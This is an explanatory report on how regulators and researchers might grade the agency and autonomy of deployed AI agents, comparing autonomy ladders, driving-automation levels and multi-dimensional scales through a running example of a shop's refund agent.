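# Measuring degrees of agency in deployed AI systems for governance

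## What it means to grade the agency of a deployed AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, in pursuit of a goal. Some agents act only after a person approves each step, while others work alone for hours on accounts and databases where a mistake can do serious damage. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed scales for grading these differences, mostly hoping that regulators and buyers could use them to match the oversight of a system to what it does. The property these scales grade is usually called agency.

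A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and works out what the shop owes. In version 1, the agent drafts the refund and a clerk issues it. Version 2 issues refunds up to $200 on its own and asks a clerk about anything larger. Version 3 issues any refund, and a manager reads the log the next day. All three run on the same model. If version 1 makes a wrong decision, a clerk loses a minute, but version 3 may repeat the mistake a few hundred times, losing the shop money each time, before anyone looks.

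Most people would supervise version 3 more closely. A regulator has to turn that intuition into a rule that works for thousands of systems its drafters have never seen. Two inspectors should give the same system the same grade, and the shop should not be able to change that grade by rewriting its brochure. A higher grade should also correspond to something that matters, or the extra supervision will go to the wrong shops.

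### Agent, agency, autonomy, capability

AI researchers used the word "agent" loosely long before language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper on the actor model, a way of building programs from parts that each perform a role when triggered. Use of the word grew rapidly in the 1990s. In 1995 Russell and Norvig's textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. The same year Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency (autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely response, initiative) from a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief and intention, and they warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". A 1999 textbook found agreement only that autonomy was central.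 Reinforcement learning researchers then used the word for any learner that acts on an environment, and around 2023 builders of language-model software adopted it too. Bent cites two papers about "agents" from one recent conference, one that links language models together to make medical decisions and another that trains agents by trial and error to play hide-and-seek.

The tool-based definition above is close to the one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its advantage is that an inspector can check it by listing the system's tools. Bent's stricter definition requires a lasting and measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal through several planned steps, and a memory of the situation that persists between interactions. Version 1 of the refund agent is a borderline case under this definition because its drafts move no money until the clerk acts. Bent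 accepts this kind of result, noting that two systems with similar architectures can fall on different sides of the line because they are deployed differently.

Careful authors use "agency" and "autonomy" in incompatible ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy in five levels by the role left to the user, and treats agency and autonomy as properties that can be adjusted separately. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools, and autonomy as the extent to which the designers let the agent run without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead treats autonomy as one of four components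 of agency, along with efficacy (how much the system can change its environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can take on).

So "version 3 has more agency than version 2" is true in the second vocabulary and false in the first, where the two versions have the same agency because they have the same tools. People using either vocabulary would agree on the facts about the shop. This report uses "agency" in the wide sense, which covers how independently and effectively a system acts and how complex a goal it pursues. This sense suits governance better because a regulator has to care about what a payment can do as well as who approves it. "Autonomy" keeps its narrower meaning, the extent to which a system operates without human involvement.

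Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up to perform at its best, regardless of what its operator allows in use. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. The gap between capability and autonomy can be wide in practice. Anthropic concluded from records of its coding agent that existing models could handle more autonomy than their users gave them.

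### Why the deployment gets the grade

A test of the model alone would give all three refund agents the same result. They differ in their orchestration code, the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and controls when to ask a human. The grade should therefore apply to the deployment, which includes the model and its software, tools, permissions, users and setting.

Osmond and Jego (2026) write in *Mind the Gap* that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, whereas an older, smaller model running in a loop with permission to write to a database has a great deal. They fault the G7's guiding principles for targeting "the most advanced" models and so missing the second system. They also describe a company that changes a system's agency without changing the model, by taking a freely available model, running it in a loop and connecting it to a live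 database.

Osmond and Jego reject the idea of levels altogether. They argue that autonomy is a structural change from a model that produces one output to a model that acts, observes the result and acts again. They are right that this loop matters, and a scale should account for it. But all three refund agents could run the same loop, and versions 2 and 3 differ only in a spending limit. Osmond and Jego also list permissions and sandboxing (walling a program off from other systems) as parts of autonomy, and both come in degrees. The loop therefore looks more like a minimum requirement for being on the scale than a reason to have no scale.

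A company can also dispute where its system ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts the dispute over Clearview AI, an American firm whose facial recognition system drew on up to three billion images. When regulators said that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. The firm kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case does not show that Clearview's argument works.

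Grading the deployment is difficult because few people can see all of it. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent may look autonomous in the traffic reaching its models even when a person later reviews every result. If version 1 and version 3 both send a request called "create refund", the model's developer may be unable to tell them apart. The shop can tell them apart, but it has an interest in how the system is graded.

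### What kind of measurement a grade is

Most proposed scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gives the hardness of minerals as the classic example. Replacing the numbers on such a scale with any others that keep the order loses no information. Averages of these numbers are therefore unreliable. Stevens attributed this to unequal intervals between levels, though he conceded that researchers who used such averages anyway often got useful results.

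Adding ordinal grades together can produce a ranking that depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose system A has grade 1 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, and system B has 3 for both. A totals 5 and B totals 6, so B looks like the greater concern. But an ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so the top efficacy level could be numbered 10 instead of 4. A would then total 11 and B still 6, which reverses the ranking although neither system has changed. *MI9* (2025), a proposal for governing agents while they run, has this problem. Its "Agency-Risk Index" combines autonomy, adaptability and continuity (keeping a persistent state between sessions) into one number with equal weights, then sorts systems into four tiers of oversight with cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The stated reason for equal weights is that each dimension calls for a different kind of control. That seems a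 better reason for keeping the grades separate, in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agentic profile.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, and for grades the main question is whether two raters give the same system the same level. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because some of it would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

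κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two inspectors sort 100 deployments into high and low autonomy. Each calls 80 of them low, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The regulator cares about the 30 systems that at least one inspector called high, and both inspectors called only 10 of those high.

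Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or legal compliance. Alpha is a related statistic that can treat a disagreement of one level as milder than a disagreement of four. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban reviewed, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. He picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the count is not an estimate for the whole field, but it suggests that reporting such figures is not a well-established practice.

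Raters can also agree perfectly on a wrong score. A score is valid if it tracks the property it is supposed to measure. Agency, like intelligence or social class, is a construct that nobody can observe directly, so people measure an observable proxy instead. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) show that even a simple proxy can mislead. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefits because of this repeatable but wrong calculation. Jacobs and Wallach also cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men by more. Averaging does not remove errors of this kind, and a regulator who lets vendors grade their own agents should expect similar bias.

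An obvious proxy for autonomy is how long an agent works before it stops. Anthropic uses this measure but calls it imperfect, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous. Test scores can also be misleading. Caban reports a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

Validity is also a property of a particular use of a score, rather than of the test that produced it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard account, in which using a score depends on a series of inferences, any of which can fail. For the refund agent, these would be inferences from a transcript of its behaviour to a score, from the score on those complaints to similar complaints, from the test to the real shop, and from there to a decision about the clerk. A grade good enough for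 comparing products may be far too weak to support that decision.

Using the grade for governance can also make it less reliable. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) argues that choosing a measure is itself a governance decision, because people adapt to whatever the authorities measure. If a law required human approval only for refunds above $200, a developer could have version 2 split a $600 refund into three $200 payments to avoid the requirement.

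### What governments want a grade for

The general idea is that oversight requirements should grow with the risk a system poses and spare systems that pose little. The case for this rests largely on the burden of supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that supervision can be expensive and can undermine an agent's purpose, which is to work without supervision. For example, if a clerk checks every refund in version 3, the system is effectively version 1 again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, identical rules for very different agents will create needless barriers in some places and dangerous gaps in others.

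The law comes closest to requiring a grade of agency in its rules on human supervision. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, but it supplies no scale of autonomy with that phrase.

A second use is deciding which systems a rule covers. The European Commission says that "AI agent" has no legal definition under the Act, but that the Act's general definition of an AI system is enough to cover agents. By contrast, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that American bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI, in a footnote, from their April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models, while leaving each bank responsible for governing whatever the guidance omits. Labeling a system "agentic" therefore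 removes it from the guidance, which is an odd incentive given that the word has no settled meaning.

Governments also want grades for testing and for liability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun an initiative on standards for agents, which its acting director described at a February 2026 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). On liability, participants in the workshop behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for the model, the tools and the deployment. A single grade for the whole system is little help with that, because it would not show that the shop removed the clerk in version 3, which a court would want to know.

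Researchers have studied the confusion over terms most closely for procurement. *Lost in Definition*, a brief by Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares leading firms' definitions of an agent on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Only autonomy appears in every definition, and the firms mean different things by it. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas McKinsey counts customer service chatbots as rudimentary agents.

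The brief describes three problems, mainly for defence agencies. Testers cannot set a standard procedure for "agents" if the word covers both a short script and a system that plans operations. Buyers who ask for "agentic capabilities" may receive a glorified chatbot or a system with more autonomy than they realised, and either would satisfy the contract. Reviewers may not know which safety and legal checks apply. Vendors can exploit this ambiguity by calling simple automation an agent to raise its price, or calling a powerful agent an assistant to escape scrutiny. These problems are plausible, but CSIS supports them only with argument. The brief documents no failed purchase and does not estimate the waste.

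The brief proposes asking what authority an organisation has given a product, and under what constraints, instead of whether the product is an agent. The brief calls this a "capability-based" taxonomy, although most of its questions concern permission and responsibility, not capability in the sense above. Formally, version 1 of the refund agent may issue no refunds, version 2 may issue refunds of up to $200, and version 3 may issue refunds of any amount. The brief also asks which human routines a system disrupts, which is harder to determine from a contract. If the clerk in version 1 gets 400 drafts a day and approves them all without reading them, the agent has nearly the authority of version 3.

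## Single ladders of autonomy, from cars to AI agents

The simplest way to grade autonomy is a ladder, a single list of levels on which each step leaves less to the human. Engineers had such ladders long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people control machines that search for and handle objects underwater, and introduced a ten-level scale for dividing a job between a person and a computer.

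In the scale's usual modern wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers the human all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

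Version 1 of the refund agent is at level 4, since it proposes one refund and leaves the clerk to issue it. Version 3 is at level 7 if the log goes to the manager automatically, or level 8 if the manager has to ask for it. Version 2 is at level 7 for a $150 refund and level 5 for a $250 one. A regulator who wants one number for version 2 must choose between the level of its typical action and that of its least supervised one, and the scale has no rule for choosing.

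Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be fully automatic at one stage and manual at the next. All three refund agents are automatic at the first two stages, because they read the complaint and look up the order without help. They differ only in who chooses the refund and who issues it. Splitting the task this way reveals a weakness in version 1, where the clerk sees the facts that the agent collected. If the agent overlooked an earlier refund on the same order, the draft will look correct and the clerk will probably approve it.

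Designers hoped such models would predict how well people work alongside a machine. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions often conflict with real-life observations. So a regulator can learn from a level how the designers divided the work between people and machine, but much less about whether the people will do their share well.

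### What the car levels assign to driver and car

The best-known ladder is for cars. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued it in 2014 as J3016 and published a much-revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in 2021. The standard first defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel.

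A feature's level then depends on who does each part of the task and who takes over when something goes wrong, which SAE calls the fallback. It also depends on whether the feature works only under certain conditions, such as particular roads or speeds. SAE calls those conditions the operational design domain.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
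|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any road a human could manage |

Adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature, since it manages speed while the driver steers. At Level 2 the car does both, but the driver still has to watch the road constantly. The largest change comes at Level 3, where a feature for freeway traffic jams, for example, does all of the driving, and the person in the driver's seat can stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 4 feature doesn't need anyone ready to take over. If it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it brings the car to a "minimal risk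 condition", typically a safe stop. SAE's Level 4 examples include a valet parking feature and a shuttle that never leaves a corporate campus. The only difference at Level 5 is that the feature has no special limit on conditions.

The user also has less power to interrupt at higher levels. Features at Levels 1 to 3 disengage as soon as the user asks, but those at Levels 4 and 5 may delay doing so.

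Lawmakers can use these levels because they mostly specify who does what, and a legal duty has to fall on someone. The SAE levels don't measure how well the car drives. They apply to the feature in use, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic jam feature. They also depend on the role that the design gives the human, so someone who ignores the road with cruise control on still counts as the driver.

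The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart*. China has gone further by issuing its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The Chinese newspaper 经济参考报 reports in *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that from July 2027 such systems must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and that a Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over. The levels let the drafters limit this monitoring duty to Level 3, since nobody has to take over at Level 4.

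The manufacturer sets a feature's level, along with its operating conditions and the instructions to users. SAE International acknowledges that the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". An inspector could drive two cars that behave identically and be unable to tell which is Level 2 and which is Level 3, because the difference may lie in whether the manufacturer tells the driver to keep watching. Grading the refund agent this way would mean letting the shop's own description of it help decide the grade. Relying on the manufacturer is more tolerable for cars wherever declaring a higher level also means taking on more responsibility, which tempts the manufacturer to declare too low a level.

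### Two complaints about the car levels

A higher level does not necessarily mean better driving, though many people read the levels as a ranking of quality. In the headline of *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) goes on to ask what it takes to be a Level 5, as if that were the next standard for a robotaxi company to meet. A valet parking feature that crawls around a single car park is Level 4, but few buyers would call it a better driver than a Level 2 feature that steers for hours on the highway under a driver's eye.

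The names of the levels probably encouraged this reading, since they ran from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full" automation. In the September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the short descriptions state the human's role instead. Level 4 is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE made the change to help readers understand the differences, and it warns that the document is not a safety standard.

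The other complaint concerns the handover at Level 3. SAE International (2021) states the human's duty in a chart: "When the feature requests, you must drive". The driver may have been reading email for half an hour when that request comes. In the Chinese report, Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology explains that the manufacturer is responsible for accidents the vehicle causes within its operating conditions, but that responsibility passes to a driver who fails to take over within ten seconds of an alert. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in that time. The 2021 edition of J3016 allows for a driver who never responds, and gives stopping in the lane as an example of what the car might do. According to Ji, the Chinese rule calls for the car to stop at the side of the road instead.

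Version 2 of the refund agent also hands over to the clerk whenever a refund exceeds $200. Its handover is easier than the car's in one respect, because the refund can wait until the clerk is free. An agent that is trading shares or defending against a network intrusion is more like the car, because it has less time to wait for a person.

### Three ladders for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's ladder grades autonomy by the role left to the user. To illustrate it, they keep the agent and the request the same at every level and change only the user's role. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

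- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the sources. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request, and it carries out none of its own suggestions until the user approves.
- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, the two divide up the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.
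- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take control or edit the output freely.
- At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only about obstacles it cannot get past, such as a missing password, or for consent to a consequential action.
- At Level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

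The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is the smallest. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the format of the report. A Level 3 agent asks what the user is looking for, whereas a Level 4 agent chooses bullet points and asks the user to approve them.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts this ladder's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

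Version 3 of the refund agent is at Level 5, assuming that the manager can only read the log and switch the agent off. Version 2 is at Level 4. Version 1 is harder to place. The agent does all the planning and the clerk merely signs off, which sounds like Level 4, but the agent executes nothing without approval, which matches part of the description of Level 1. Two inspectors could therefore defend placements three levels apart. There is also some doubt about who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and in a shop that is arguably the customer, who has no control over any of the three versions. The placements here treat the shop's staff as the user because an oversight rule would address them.

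*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls. The lowest level is a "simple processor", a program that just prints or stores the model's output. In a "router", the model's answer selects one of two paths that a developer wrote. In a "tool call" system, the model picks a function and its arguments. A "multi-step agent" runs in a loop, and the model determines what to do next and whether to continue. The highest level is a "fully autonomous agent", which writes and runs new code.

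This ladder is easier to apply, because each level corresponds to a recognisable line or two of code. But all three refund agents are multi-step agents if the model chooses the next step. The $200 limit in version 2 doesn't change its level, because it is just another condition in the developer's code. Suppose the shop rewrote version 3 as a fixed script, in which the model reads the complaint and fills in an amount, and the program pays it. The script would fall to the tool-call level, below version 1, although it would still pay out any sum with nobody watching.

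Mitchell and colleagues say that their levels track both decreasing input from the user and decreasing code from the developer, but one often decreases without the other. For example, a coding agent that writes its own scripts but asks its user before running each one reaches their top level, where the system is supposedly in control, while Feng and colleagues would give it a low level of autonomy.

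Mitchell and colleagues' main claim about the ladder is that risks to people grow as users give up control. They reached it by collecting product descriptions, surveys and news reports, listing values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoning about how greater autonomy affects each. Some of the reasoning is persuasive, such as the point that an early error in a multi-step agent can spread through every later step. But they do not compare accident rates between levels, and the refund script suggests that a model's control over its program is only a rough guide to the damage it can do.

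The third ladder is part of a larger scheme for describing progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) grades models by performance and generality, then adds six levels of autonomy that describe how people and the AI work together. At Level 0 there is no AI. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, like a grammar checker. At Level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role, but only when a human invokes it, for example to summarise documents. At Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4, "expert", the AI drives the interaction while the human gives feedback or performs sub-tasks. At Level 5, "agent", it is fully autonomous.

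"Consultant" refers to the AI in this scheme but to the user in that of Feng and colleagues. A contract for "a consultant-level agent" could therefore mean a system that responds only when asked or one that runs the project and occasionally asks the user for advice.

Morris and colleagues also list the capability that "unlocks" each level of autonomy. For Level 5 they expected this to be an AGI better than 99% of skilled adults, or a superintelligence, and they marked autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. Version 3 does not need that much capability to issue refunds unattended. The table seems to have been designed for open-ended assistants, and it is a poor guide to narrow jobs.

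| Ladder | What it ranks by | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | What the computer does before and after involving a human | 4 | 7 up to $200, 5 above | 7 or 8 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4, arguably 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of program flow | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
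| Morris and colleagues | The style of human-AI interaction | 4, or 2 if the clerk requests each draft | 4 | 5 |

None of the three AI ladders clearly separates version 1 from version 2, though they differ in whether the shop can lose money before a human looks. Feng and colleagues notice a similar problem higher up the ladder. They write that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous poses much the same risk as one that needs none.

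### Whether autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability and its environment. If so, regulators would need to assess deployments as well as models, and they could cap autonomy without necessarily limiting how good a product could be.

The refund agents support the claim. The shop can switch between the versions by changing a few lines of code and somebody's job description, without changing the model. A shop that lets a bad agent issue refunds unsupervised will lose money, but the agent will be no less autonomous. Morris and colleagues take a compatible view, that capability makes new ways of working possible but doesn't determine which one people choose.

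"Autonomy" can mean either that an agent acts without supervision or that it succeeds without supervision. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) found both meanings in existing definitions and graded supervision and autonomy-as-capability on separate scales. Feng and colleagues define autonomy in the first sense, but the test they propose, assisted evaluation, leans toward the second. It assigns a level according to the least user help an agent needs to pass a set of tasks. Swapping a better model into an agent could therefore raise its level with no change in its design. A clumsy version 3 would also score lower than a skilful one, because it would need help to pass, even though both run with nobody to ask for help. That ranking is backwards for a regulator, since the clumsy one needs more watching. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that capability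 benchmarks, the usual way of evaluating agents, are not enough to measure autonomy.

Some levels also depend on skills that a designer cannot simply switch on. A Level 3 agent has to recognise when its user's opinion would help, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that their upper three levels may work well only if the AI can tell when to ask for help. If a nominal Level 4 agent judges this badly, it will make consequential decisions that its user expected to see first, as a Level 5 agent would. Version 2 avoids the problem because its limit is a number that ordinary code can check.

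Feng's claim therefore holds best for controls outside the model, such as spending limits, required approvals and withheld permissions. It is weaker where the model decides when to involve a human. A regulator could reasonably accept a developer's description of the outside controls after reading the code, but ask for test results on when the model involves a human.

### What an agent has in place of the driving task

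Cars all do roughly the same job, and SAE defined that job before grading how much of it the car or the driver does. Ladders for AI agents modeled on SAE's lack this advantage, because an agent's job is whatever its user requests. The research agent in the example from Feng and colleagues could analyze economic data in the morning and buy plane tickets in the afternoon with the same tools, and its user would be an approver throughout. The agent also makes choices of a kind that SAE deliberately left out of its definition of driving. When asked to help someone understand an economic question, it may pick the research questions itself, which is closer to choosing the destination than to steering.

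The car levels lose some of their meaning when copied directly to AI agents. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) presents a ladder for artificial agents that runs from no autonomy, through full autonomy "in some conditions", to full autonomy in all conditions. For a car, "all conditions" means every road a human could handle. It is unclear what the phrase would mean for a software agent with a web browser, or how anyone would check whether the agent met that standard.

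A narrow agent can have a real equivalent, though. For refunds, the bounded task is to read the complaint, look up the order, work out the sum and pay it. Version 2 has an operating condition, refunds of up to $200. When a case falls outside it, the agent can leave the refund pending, which is its minimal risk condition because the customer has to wait but the shop loses almost nothing. In SAE's terms, version 2 would be at Level 4 for this task, since it doesn't need a clerk to be available. Version 1 would be near Level 2, with the clerk completing and supervising the work, and version 3, which has no limit, would be at Level 5. These levels separate the three versions better than any of the AI ladders does, but assigning them requires defining the task first.

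The match between cars and agents is still imperfect. An automated car above Level 2 has to operate only within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 3 feature must recognise when it is about to leave them. Code can check whether a sum exceeds $200, but a condition such as "ordinary complaints only" would be useless unless the agent could reliably spot an unusual complaint. Stopping is not always safe either, because an agent that halts after cancelling an order but before refunding it leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money.

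Feng and colleagues come closest to filling the gap with their proposed autonomy certificates, which would hold only for a stated set of tools and a stated environment and would need renewal if either changed. But a certificate that lets an agent make payments does not specify which payments are part of its job. The car industry left such detail to separate groups. In an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), one of the people behind J3016 compared it to a constitution, under which other groups write their own definitions for particular areas. Agents could have the same arrangement, with general levels and a separate definition of the task for each line of work. Shops and payment companies could probably agree on a definition for refunds fairly quickly, but it is much less clear how to define the task of a personal assistant with a browser and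 its owner's passwords.

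## Scales with several dimensions

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) grades systems on three dimensions instead of one, and uses a washing machine to explain why. A washing machine completes its cycle without help, so a scale that graded only human involvement would rank it above a bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers through a damaged building.

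ALFUS came from a working group that began in 2003 under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with members from the armed forces, civilian agencies and their contractors. They wanted common terms for specifying and testing machines with no operator aboard, whether in the air, on land or at sea. The group first called its subject "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". It has three axes:

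- Human independence depends on measures such as the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, and the share of the plan that people write beforehand.
- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and decisions, coordination with other machines, and the ability to replan.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference. One proposed measure divides the number of moves open to the machine by the number that serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If no move works, the ratio is infinite. A bridge barely wider than the vehicle can also have a ratio of 1, so the group added a separate rating for how hard a correct move is to carry out.

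An ant and a fully autonomous military vehicle might get the same grade for human independence, but they would differ on the other two axes. All three versions of the refund agent do the same modest job in the same setting, so they would differ only on human independence. ALFUS covers only machines that act on the physical world, but its reference levels are easy to apply to the refund agent. Version 1 would be near level 4, where people approve the machine's decisions, and version 3 near level 10, where human interaction approaches zero.

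A high ALFUS grade is good for the buyer. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability a vehicle has. People who grade AI agents for governance usually expect a higher grade to mean more risk and more oversight. The two expectations concern different dangers, because a more capable vehicle is less likely to get stuck but can do more harm when it follows a bad order.

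The axes also overlap. A mission's difficulty depends partly on where it happens, and the group considered merging the mission and environment axes. An environment's difficulty also depends on the machine, because a large vehicle can cross a wide ditch and a small one can cross a narrow bridge.

To score a vehicle, an evaluator breaks its mission into subtasks, scores each subtask on each metric and takes weighted averages up to the level of the mission. In the framework's worked example, a subtask has scores of 6 and 8 with weights of 1 and 1.2, and its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. With the same formula and weights, two scores of 10 would combine to 11 out of 10. Dividing by the total weight, 2.2, would fix this and give about 7.1 in the worked example. A more serious problem is that averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge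 that they may not be.

### Which dimensions researchers chose for AI

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They declined to draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

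- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

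Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Underspecification is much of the reason people use agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that driverless taxis would be useless to the public if passengers had to specify every action on the way. Underspecification also creates risk, because a person who never specified the steps may not foresee them.

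Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact but is not the same thing. They argue that many factory robots are highly autonomous yet have no agency, because they work only inside the factory and affect only the intended product. This distinction is sensible, but their four dimensions do not quite capture it. A welding robot affects the world directly, with no human in between. It is less worrying because it can affect so little of the world, and none of the dimensions measures that.

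*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic products, uses the four characteristics as a loose definition of the systems it covers. Those systems must have a combination of the characteristics "to some significant degree".

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability to unexpected events, and independent execution. It describes agenticness as distinct from both generality and performance, but its definitions include elements of both. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and the paper's example of environmental complexity is a system that plays every board game expertly, compared with one that plays only chess. Independent execution is the extent to which a system can "reliably" achieve its goals with little supervision.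 A version 3 that handled complaints in forty languages would therefore have more agenticness than an English-only one, although both would issue the same refunds with the same supervision.

Dung, a philosopher, wrote *Understanding Artificial Agency* partly to ask whether agency can give a being moral status and when AI systems might seek power. He takes two dimensions from Chan and colleagues, planning and the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation, which he calls efficacy. He adds goal-directedness, autonomy and intentionality. Most of these have a minimal and a more demanding form. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting by itself, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on learning than on what its designers built in. A chatbot that waits for a prompt fails the minimal test. Version 3 arguably fails it too if it runs only when a complaint arrives,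 although it pays out money with nobody watching. Dung counts a system as intentional if it has beliefs and can reflect on its own reasons for acting and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether a system could qualify in some other way. An inspector would have great difficulty checking for beliefs or for this kind of reflection.

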